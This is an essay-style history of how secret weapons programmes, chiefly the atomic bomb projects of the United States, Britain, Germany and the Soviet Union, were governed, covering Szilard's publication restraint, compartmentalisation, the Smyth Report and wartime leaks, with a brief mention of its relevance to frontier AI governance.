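# Governing dangerous technologies developed in secret by rival states

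## The programmes and the problem of governing them

Several times in the twentieth century, governments secretly developed exceptionally destructive weapons because they believed a rival was doing the same. The best-known case is the atomic bomb of the Second World War. Others are the hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile, and the biological weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. A small number of officials, officers and scientists decided how much to spend, what dangers to accept and whether to carry on. Most of the outsiders who would normally debate such decisions knew little or nothing about them.

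The problem of governing these programmes starts when governments keep them secret out of fear of a rival. Secrecy then keeps out the people who might have noticed that the fear was exaggerated or that the purpose of the work had changed. Neither danger nor rivalry alone creates this problem, since governments regulate many dangerous things and compete over many harmless ones.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, describes how the managers of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, deliberately kept Congress out of it. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime research for President Franklin Roosevelt, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Roosevelt paid for the early work out of discretionary funds instead. Bush had guessed that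 the expanded programme would cost $400 million, but it cost about $2 billion. When members of Congress tried to find out where the money was going, officials sent them away. Officials later told a few legislators about the project so that they could approve further spending and keep their colleagues quiet, while wartime censors restricted what the press could report.

Work began out of fear of a German bomb, and the American bomb was originally meant as a deterrent. But as the project grew, the people in charge mostly came to assume that they would use it against Japan, whether or not Japan had a bomb of its own. According to Wellerstein, fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Congress never considered the question, though an informed Congress might well have reached the same decision in the middle of a war.

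Secrecy also cut off scientific criticism, which sometimes harmed the project itself. In 1941 the British sent Washington the MAUD report, in which a committee of their scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible, and heard nothing back. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to ask why. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), he found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, had filed the report away without showing it to his own scientists. If the findings had been published in an open journal, other scientists would have read them.

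Governing these secret programmes involves deciding whether to start, how fast to go, whom to tell and when to stop. Most of these decisions come before there is a finished weapon to control. Once weapons are in the field, the questions are who may order a launch, how crews guard a warhead and how many missiles a treaty allows. Governing secret programmes also differs from regulating hazardous products that companies sell openly. A medicines regulator can demand trial data, other researchers can repeat the trials, journalists can buy the drug and injured patients can sue.

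### Fission and the shortage of material

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron, an uncharged particle, strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists in Berlin, found the evidence in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out within weeks what had happened. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a single split releases about 200 million electron volts of energy, against a few electron volts for the most energetic chemical reactions. Each split also releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 put their number at between 2 and 3.5 on average, enough for a chain reaction to grow exponentially. Good physicists in any country could have the idea of a bomb, but very few countries could produce either of the two materials that would work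 in one. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the common uranium-238, so separating them takes enormous plants. Plutonium is made from uranium-238 inside a nuclear reactor and can then be extracted chemically, which is easier than separating uranium but still requires reactors and a heavily shielded chemical industry.

"It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb," the Danish nuclear theorist Niels Bohr told colleagues at Princeton in April 1939, and he thought this ruled a bomb out. Others also kept running into the difficulty of producing the material. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account by the physicist Henry Smyth, lists three questions as the most pressing in the summer of 1940. Two were about material: whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale, and whether the substances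 for a reactor could be obtained in sufficient purity and quantity. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee*, a wartime assessment for the American government, estimated that separating enough uranium would take three to five years, and called that optimistic. Bohr was right about the scale of the effort, but the United States undertook it anyway. About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went to the plants that produced the material for the bombs.

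The bottleneck matters for governance as well as engineering. A separation plant needs ore, electricity and thousands of workers, which give an outside authority more to inspect than an idea passed on in a letter.

Physicists saw the danger within weeks of the discovery of fission. In March 1939 George Pegram, a dean at Columbia University, told the US Navy that uranium might release "a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive", though he thought the chance was small. Badash and colleagues attribute the fear more to the expectation that German physicists had seen the same possibility than to the weapon itself. They found no record of anyone raising a moral objection at the American Physical Society's meeting that April, where members debated how much of the landscape such an explosion would destroy.

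On 22 April 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurement of the neutrons released in uranium fission in *Nature*. Two days later two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. By 26 April a British minister was asking the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain all the Belgian uranium they could, and on 29 April a German government conference decided to secure every stock of uranium in the country. One openly published paper had prompted two governments to try to secure uranium within a week, which is a difficulty for the view that openness alone is the answer to secret programmes.

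### The programmes

Nine programmes make up most of the record, several of them running at the same time.

- Germany's atomic project, 1939–1945. Army Ordnance set it up and later handed it to the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency, and it ended with Germany's defeat, short of a working reactor, as the historian Mark Walker recounts.
- The American atomic bomb, 1939–1946. A small Uranium Committee began the work, the Army took it over in 1942 under General Leslie Groves, and after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 it passed to a civilian commission at the start of 1947.
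- The British atomic bomb, 1940–1943. The MAUD committee and then an organisation with the cover name Tube Alloys, under the industrialist Wallace Akers, ran it until Britain merged it into the American project; Britain started again alone in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952.
- Japan's atomic projects, 1941–1945. The physicist Yoshio Nishina led one for the army and Bunsaku Arakatsu another for the navy, and both ended with Japan's defeat, far from a weapon, chiefly for want of uranium and of priority, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Japanese Atomic Bomb Project* (2016).
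- The Soviet atomic bomb, 1943–1949. Earlier work had lapsed when Germany invaded; Igor Kurchatov directed the revived science, Stalin's security chief Lavrentiy Beria took overall charge in 1945, and the effort reached its goal with a test in August 1949.
- The hydrogen bomb, 1950–1955. This far more powerful weapon draws on the fusion of light nuclei; President Harry Truman ordered work on it under the civilian commission, the first full American test came in November 1952, and Kurchatov's scientists tested a comparable weapon three years later.
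- Long-range missiles, from the early 1950s. Sergei Korolev led the Soviet work and General Bernard Schriever the American, and development ended in deployment on both sides, with a first agreed cap on numbers in 1972.
- American biological weapons, 1942–1969. The Army ran most of the programme from Camp Detrick in Maryland, and President Richard Nixon ended it.
- Soviet biological weapons, from the 1920s to 1992. The military ran the programme, latterly in part through a nominally civilian organisation, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered it to stop.

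### Terms

*Classification* is a state's legal marking of information as secret, with penalties for disclosure. American officials choose between three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to the harm they expect from a leak (Brennan Center, a legal research institute). The level also affects how documents are handled. Wellerstein (2022) writes in *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* that in the past an official could sometimes send a Secret document by registered mail, while a Top Secret one had to travel with an armed courier.

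*Restricted Data* is the US legal category under which nuclear weapons information is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Congress introduced the category in 1946. The current definition, in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Wellerstein, who has never been a government scientist, points out that the law would cover a bomb design he worked out on his own. Congress made the category as wide as it could and allowed officials only to narrow it, so that they could not keep extending their own secrecy.

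It is uncertain whether that rule would survive a legal challenge. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by the activist Howard Morland, and won a preliminary injunction. Morland's side then showed that he had pieced the article together from unclassified sources, and the government had the case declared moot before the appeal judges could rule. Wellerstein knows of no other case that has tested the rule in court, so judges have had very little say in how far nuclear secrecy may reach.

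*Compartmentalisation* means dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their task requires; most Manhattan Project workers did not know that they were helping to make a bomb. *Publication restraint* means that scientists voluntarily withhold results they think dangerous. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi to join in delaying the publication of papers on neutrons. Smyth attributes both the first attempts at such restraint and the first appeals for government money largely to a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilard.

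A *perceived race* is a belief that a rival is pursuing the same technology and may get it first, whether or not this is true. The American fear of a German bomb is the standard example, since Germany never mounted a full production effort. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, doubts that Washington would have spent so much on so futuristic a weapon without credible reports of the German project, or that the Soviet Union would have made a comparable effort without the American one. The Soviet effort also shows a *security dilemma*, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe and respond in kind. The United States began its bomb as protection against Germany, and Soviet leaders scaled up their own programme immediately after Hiroshima. A *lead* is the time by which one programme is ahead of its nearest rival. Measured by first tests, the American lead over the Soviet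 Union in atomic bombs was about four years.

An *early warning* is a statement of a technology's dangers made to decision-makers while the choice is still open. In the spring of 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both then at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons others had assumed, and wrote a secret memorandum to the British government. They warned that no shelter would protect against such a weapon and that "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb" (quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Early Atomic Science*, 2014), so their warning was also an argument for building one. *Internal dissent* is opposition to a programme's aims or conduct by people who work in it, whether by argument, refusal, resignation or disclosure. Near the end of the war a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago tried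 to open a discussion about the shift from deterring Germany to bombing Japan, but those in power never took their proposals seriously.

The remaining terms describe ways to control a technology. *Civilian control* puts it under officials who answer to elected government and are outside the armed forces, as Congress did with atomic energy in 1946. *International control* puts a technology, or the materials for it, under an authority above individual states. The United States proposed such an authority for atomic energy at the United Nations that year, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In the 1970s, for example, Washington and Moscow used satellites to count each other's missile silos. *Renunciation* is a state's decision to give up a weapon or programme without waiting for others to do the same, as Nixon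 did with biological weapons.

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI or Anthropic in 2026. Ord offers the atomic bomb's history as a reference case for people working on AI and other technologies that could change the world. He cautions that companies may now lead development instead of governments, and without a world war driving them.

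## Scientists who withheld their own results

Wellerstein points out that physicists themselves brought secrecy into American science. They started in 1939, seven years before Congress created the Restricted Data category. Their first attempt to restrict publication collapsed that April. The second, in 1940, worked so well that American research on fission had nearly vanished from the journals by the time the United States entered the war. Leo Szilard, who had been worrying about the problem since 1933, was behind much of this effort.

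### A patent for the Admiralty

Szilard left Berlin that spring and ended up in London. In September he read a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who dismissed atomic energy on an industrial scale as moonshine. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how it might be done. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. The military use was easy to imagine because he had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, the year before.

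Nobody knew of such an element. Szilard first suspected beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He still applied for a patent in March 1934. At the time, an inventor in Britain could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so Szilard assigned the part about chain reactions to the Admiralty. It stayed secret from 1936 until 1949.

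*Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart (1976), describes a letter from Leo Szilard to the head of physics at Oxford. Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he hoped to make money from his chain reaction patent. In December 1938 Szilard gave up on the chain reaction and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, just as Hahn and Strassmann were discovering fission in Berlin. He cancelled the withdrawal five weeks later.

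Katja Grace studied these efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she found it unclear whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the technology or to bring it to the military's attention, and concluded that it did neither. In his own account, Szilard firmly stated that he wanted secrecy, though he recorded this about 25 years later.

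### The spring of 1939

Uranium could be the element Szilard had been looking for if fission released neutrons. In January 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to urge secrecy on Fermi. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, about 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

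On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that physicists might need to stop publishing on this subject and that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned that he was working on fission, but did not bring up secrecy. No cable came. Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and on 18 March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

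Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing in separate experiments. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. Fermi disliked the delay but accepted it because Szilard and their fellow physicist Edward Teller outvoted him. Once he heard about the *Nature* paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the crucial number of neutrons per fission. He also thought that if the Americans kept withholding their results, the French would do the same, since otherwise the French would be sharing results and getting none in return.

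The promised cable finally went out on 31 March, signed by Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré and a friend of Halban's. Under its plan, physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had found what first. The journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists and a competing group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised their support. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the country. Even Bohr, who doubted that the plan could work, drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

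The French refused. "Question studied my opinion is to publish now," Joliot-Curie cabled. Weart pieced together their reasons from their papers and recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. His team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and they needed to be first in order to raise money for it. They could not believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two Central European refugees on the fringes of Columbia. An American news release had also wrongly described their discovery as a mere confirmation of work by the Washington group, which had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. To the French, it looked as if the secret was already out and someone else was getting the credit.

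Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, this decision was also based on a misunderstanding. Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and concluded that they had leaked. In fact, Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, who had promised to keep quiet.

In their second paper, on 22 April, the French estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and some of them went to their governments within days. According to MIRI's summary, the paper caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Weart says more cautiously that it prompted officially supported research into nuclear energy in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union. Weart's claim is safer, because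 in April 1939 nobody had seriously considered separating enough uranium-235 for a bomb.

### Graphite, plutonium and Breit's committee

Physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans carried on. By October scientists around the world had already published almost a hundred articles on the subject, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Szilard pressed the government's Uranium Committee to act, and suggested paying young physicists who agreed not to publish, since they had not yet made their names and had the most to lose. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer told him that if the scientists wanted censorship, they could organise it themselves.

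Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper arguing that a uranium and graphite reactor would probably work, but asked the editor to delay printing it. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government, proposing to publish it unless the government asked him not to and took some action of its own. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

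The most important result concerned graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more readily. A good moderator must absorb very few neutrons itself. That spring Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it extremely low, so graphite would work. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, and Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram, who had changed his mind since the year before, asked Fermi not to publish, and Fermi agreed.

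In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper he had written for the *Physical Review*. Turner had worked out how a reactor would turn uranium-238 into the element later called plutonium, which nobody had yet made. He saw it as a way to get energy out of the common form of uranium. According to Ord, Szilard saw that the bigger advantage was the easier chemical separation. Szilard asked Turner to delay the paper, implying that an official scheme for withholding such work already existed, and Turner did so.

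Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had made neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium in Turner's sequence, but had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was organising a more systematic effort. After talking at length with Szilard and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian émigré, he proposed a censorship committee at a meeting of the National Research Council, the working arm of the National Academy of Sciences. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to around the beginning of June. According to the Academy's history, Breit proposed the committee in the spring and the Academy made it formal in June, so the proposal probably dates from April.

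Under the scheme, journal editors sent papers they were unsure about publishing to Breit, who circulated them to a small subcommittee and told the editors its decision. Researchers who needed a withheld paper could still see it. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on their authors' public spirit. Within a year 237 journals were cooperating, in every field that touched on defence, although no law required them to. Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the scheme six months earlier but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that winter, they sent their findings to the *Physical Review*, and the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to a review in Inference (2021).

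In a telephone interview, AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled naming his subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He also recalled leaving Szilard out because some people were prejudiced against him.

### Testing the case for restraint

The argument for withholding a result has four premises: the result would help a rival, the rival will not soon find it independently, enough of the people who know it will agree to keep quiet, and their silence will reveal nothing. If all four are true, withholding the result delays the rival, though it cannot keep the result hidden forever.

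Even experts could not always tell which results would help a rival. McMillan and Abelson did not recognize the significance of what they had published, and Turner missed the main advantage of his own idea. Szilard judged better than any of them in 1940, but in 1935 he had asked colleagues to keep quiet about mechanisms that could not have worked.

Physicists in other countries also found many of these results independently. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard. After news of fission spread, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer, a theorist at Berkeley, all saw the possibility within about a week of each other. According to Ord, the Germans worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, less than two months after Turner, so his silence cannot have delayed them much, although Weart thought his paper could have given them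 an essential clue. Restraint may have delayed the Soviets more, since they learned about plutonium only in 1943 and only through spies, but they had apparently also overlooked the neptunium paper for three years.

Graphite makes a better case for restraint, because the Germans' own result was wrong. Later in 1940 they measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs, perhaps with impure samples, and got more than twice Fermi's figure. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water whose main source was a single plant in Norway. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

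Publishing Fermi's graphite measurement could have helped Germany build a reactor only if German physicists had noticed it. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that nobody in Germany appears to have noticed. A paper by Fermi, who had won a Nobel Prize in 1938, would have been harder to miss. But the Germans would still have needed very pure graphite, about 50 tonnes of uranium (a heavy-water reactor needs only one or two), and an efficient arrangement of the two materials, which they did not try until February 1945. The Soviets had the right figure and still ruled out a graphite reactor, because they considered only a uniform mixture of graphite and uranium, which does not work with natural uranium. So withholding the figure probably made a German reactor somewhat less likely, but it is hard to argue that it was decisive.

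According to MIRI, Grace similarly thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She adds that this may not have mattered much, since the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Grace's verdict as "at best limited or ambiguous success".

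In 1939 the hardest part was getting enough people to agree, because a single team could defeat the scheme. Much the same scheme worked in 1940. The obvious difference was the war. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army while Breit was writing to editors. But the 1940 request also came from a member of the National Academy, and the journals could enforce it. The 1939 cable had also offered to protect priority, so that offer alone cannot explain why the later scheme worked. By 1940 only the Americans still had to agree, because the British and French had already stopped publishing. There was also less to keep secret, since the chain reaction was public knowledge.

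### What the silence gave away

TIME reported that the Academy and the Research Council had publicly announced the censorship, which was meant to keep research of indirect military value from the enemy. The magazine also noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

Soviet physicists concluded that the scientists whose names were missing from American journals were working on a bomb. Ord dates this to 1940, but 1942 is much more likely. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* was still printing work as sensitive as the neptunium paper, Breit's committee was only getting started, and the United States had no real bomb programme to reveal. The best-known warning based on the missing names is a letter that the young physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin in 1942. By then Soviet spies had obtained a summary of the MAUD report, so the missing names confirmed what Moscow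 had other reasons to believe.

Missing papers can suggest to a rival that capable people think a technology can be built, though not how to build it. Ord counts the mere fact that a bomb was feasible among the most important secrets, because governments hesitated to spend heavily without knowing it. He doubts that the Americans had any realistic way to avoid this side effect. Similarly, German officials supposedly deduced from gaps in American chemistry journals that the Allies had nerve agents. The story is best treated as unconfirmed, but if true, it would show that missing papers can also mislead, since the Allies had no such weapons in service.

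### Bohr's case for openness

Bohr objected to withholding results on both practical and principled grounds. His practical objection was that physicists could not keep truly important results from military experts, and that the matter was public anyway. He was largely right that it was public. Badash and colleagues describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

Bohr's principled objection was that secrecy would damage science and, through it, the prospects for peace. He had spent decades helping to build an international community of physicists, in which people from hostile countries could work together and correct each other. He thought the world needed more of this, and that science could rise above national disputes only if it stayed completely open. Physicists who hid results from one another for their governments' sake would be giving up one of the few working examples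 of international trust. Ord notes that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a personal interest in opposing secrecy, because they wanted to publish their own discoveries. That is harder to say of Bohr, who went along with the 1939 scheme despite his doubts.

Like the Germans, Halban and Kowarski, who had escaped to England when France fell, overestimated how many neutrons carbon absorbs. The British regarded graphite as an unlikely choice until the Americans told them about the error. Open publication could have corrected the British mistake sooner, but it might also have corrected the German one. In 1940 Szilard thought this risk was too great. Later, both he and Teller argued strongly for open publication.

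## How secret research was organised and whether it stayed secret

Breit's committee could only ask physicists to keep their work secret. Once the Army took over the American bomb project in 1942, it could keep them in fenced sites, read their letters and decide whom they talked to. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that the government could supply the necessary infrastructure, but also demanded and institutionalised secrecy.

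### Groves's organisation

The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and put Leslie Groves in charge that September, according to OSTI's *The Manhattan Project*, a short history from the US Energy Department. Groves thought the war left no time for the usual scientific caution, and that scientists would have to go from laboratory research to production in record time. Ord estimates that the government spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after Groves's appointment as in the three years before.

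Most lines of command ended with Groves. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico where scientists designed the bombs, an Army officer ran the post and Robert Oppenheimer ran the research, and both reported to Groves. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, advised him on technical matters. Groves faced little interference from above. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it spared him most of the politics of a peacetime project.

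Nobody knew at the start which way of producing material for a bomb would work, so the project tried several at once. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235 by three different methods, while Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium in reactors. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. Ord finds it remarkable that the two routes led to bombs dropped only three days apart, and partly credits good scheduling and a willingness to spend. The timing is a little less remarkable given that the project had already tested a plutonium bomb three weeks before Hiroshima.

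By the end of August 1945 the American effort had cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The total was about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, or roughly nine days of American war spending. Two-thirds of the money went on construction and about 8 per cent on research and development, half of it at Los Alamos.

Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial, but only one of many critical components. The project depended on scientists more than its budget suggests, because good ones were scarce at any price. Ord doubts that any of the warring countries could have found many more top scientists before the war ended. He cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the American project.

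In June 1944 the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand Americans, not counting several thousand soldiers. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on it at one time or another. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, could hardly have trusted that many people with the whole secret.

### Compartments, and an exception at Los Alamos

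The historian Robert Seidel writes in *Here's your damned organization chart* that scientists at Columbia, Chicago and Berkeley knew about their own part of the work but not about operations elsewhere. Many people on the Manhattan Project learned what they had been making only when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima. Someone who saw what Los Alamos was ordering might have worked out what it was doing, so the laboratory bought goods through an office in Los Angeles, which received them and sent them on, according to *Manhattan District History*, the laboratory's official history (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961).

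Groves wanted the same divisions inside Los Alamos. Many of the scientists Oppenheimer hoped to recruit had already worked on other military research, and they strongly opposed compartmentalisation within a laboratory. They argued that physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers would have to solve unforeseeable problems together and have a bomb ready by the time the material for it arrived. People who know only their own task often cannot tell which of their results a colleague needs.

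Hawkins and colleagues describe the solution as a trade in which scientists could talk freely inside the laboratory but accepted more isolation from everyone outside it. This isolation was one reason for choosing a remote mesa about 40 miles by road from Santa Fe. Oppenheimer, not the Army, took charge of security policy within the laboratory, which guaranteed that officers would not control what scientists told one another. Groves had first planned to make the scientists military officers. He backed down when recruits objected, reserving the right to commission them later, but never did so.

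The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes how secrecy worked from day to day at Los Alamos. Scientists could see a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Nobody regulated conversation, though the laboratory urged people to think before they spoke. In May 1943 Oppenheimer started a colloquium, soon held weekly, where scientists discussed the whole laboratory's problems. Groves called it a security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the work would also understand why they had to keep it secret. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules or engineering details at Oak Ridge and Chicago, although Los Alamos badly needed that information.

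In return for this freedom, residents lived under other restrictions. From December 1943 censors read their personal mail, and until the autumn of 1944 they could leave the area only in an emergency. Residents themselves were not especially careful with documents, and night patrols picked up about thirty unsecured ones a week.

Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse whom Oppenheimer had chosen as his deputy, thought the arrangement was still too restrictive. He expected the security rules to cut Los Alamos off from the other sites it depended on. He resigned in April 1943, telling Oppenheimer that compartmentalisation meant doing "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

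It is hard to say how much the exception sped up the bomb, since there was no compartmentalised Los Alamos to compare it with. David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the official history, was also one of Oppenheimer's administrators and had reason to think well of the arrangement. But the idea that it helped fits with what happened elsewhere in the project, which realised only very late in the war that its methods of separating uranium worked much better in combination than singly. Ord does not blame compartmentalisation for the delay, though people are likely to miss this sort of connection when each can see only one plant.

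### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Compartmentalisation could also put people in danger. Staff at Oak Ridge were handling and storing uranium without knowing that too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction and give off a lethal burst of radiation.

Richard Feynman, who had joined the project before finishing his doctorate, tells the story in *Los Alamos From Below*. Emilio Segrè, a senior physicist at Los Alamos, had visited the plant and seen boxes of material stored in large lots. When Feynman went to look, he found the situation even worse than Segrè had reported. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* describes people wheeling glass containers of uranium solution around the site. The Army told Feynman not to inform the staff of the danger. He replied, as others had suggested beforehand, that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety on those terms.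 The Army then let him explain the danger.

Feynman was recalling these events decades later and liked a good story, but the underlying problem is easy to believe. Explaining the danger meant explaining that the material could sustain a chain reaction, which came close to revealing what it was for. The staff could not ask about a hazard they had never heard of, and the physicists who understood it worked more than a thousand miles away. Later programmes concealed accidents that did happen, but this one was avoided because someone with enough authority crossed from one compartment of the project into another.

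### The Soviet project

Kurchatov's project was tiny compared with the Manhattan Project. In 1943 it had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. It grew quickly once Beria took charge after Hiroshima. Like Groves, Beria was a powerful administrator with no training in physics, and he relied on a scientific director. Kurchatov's job was broader than Oppenheimer's because he directed the science of the whole programme, not just one laboratory.

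The penalties for failure were very different in the American and Soviet projects. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) and Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), two histories of the Soviet effort, suggest that its leaders had reason to fear execution if the first test failed. This made them cautious about technology. The Americans had tried every route to a bomb because they did not know which would work. Once one had succeeded, Stalin chose to follow it as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

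Uranium was harder to obtain than knowledge. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

The Soviet atomic bomb project was relaxed about secrecy in its early years. When the physicist Anatoli Alexandrov got lost on his first visit to its main laboratory, in Moscow, a local child told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. Ord suggests that the Soviets were less careful because they were behind and had less for a spy to steal. They became much stricter after the war. In 1946 they set up a weapons design laboratory in Sarov, a closed town that disappeared from Soviet maps.

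### The Smyth Report and the 1946 law

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report. Groves had commissioned it. He knew that thousands of scientists would soon go home and that some of what they knew would get out. By publishing much of it, he could draw a clear line between what they were free to discuss and what they could go to prison for revealing. Some officials also thought that citizens of a democracy should know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets would soon learn most of the report's contents anyway.

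The report covered uranium separation, reactors and plutonium production. It left out the design of the plutonium bomb and some other important details. One sentence in the first edition mentioned a problem with running reactors. Groves's staff had meant to withhold this, so they removed the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the missing sentence and realised that it mattered.

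Historians disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Ord thinks it helped relatively little, because spies had already supplied much of the information and the report mainly confirmed it. Gordin thinks it was useful as a general guide, a list of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of engineers who were new to the subject. Both can be right. Kurchatov could read the spies' reports, but Beria would not have shared them with thousands of engineers, who could all be given a published book.

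The line Groves drew rested largely on wartime powers. In 1946 Congress gave it a permanent legal basis by creating Restricted Data, a category that made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it was produced. The maximum penalty for passing on such information to harm the United States was death.

Congress also ended the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos. By then, some atomic secrets had already reached Moscow.

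### Leaks and spies

Between September 1943 and the end of the war, investigators looked into more than 1,500 leaks about the bomb project, as well as about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. These figures come from the project's official history, as summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, for example, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about "the devastating energy contained in minute quantities of Uranium 235". Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

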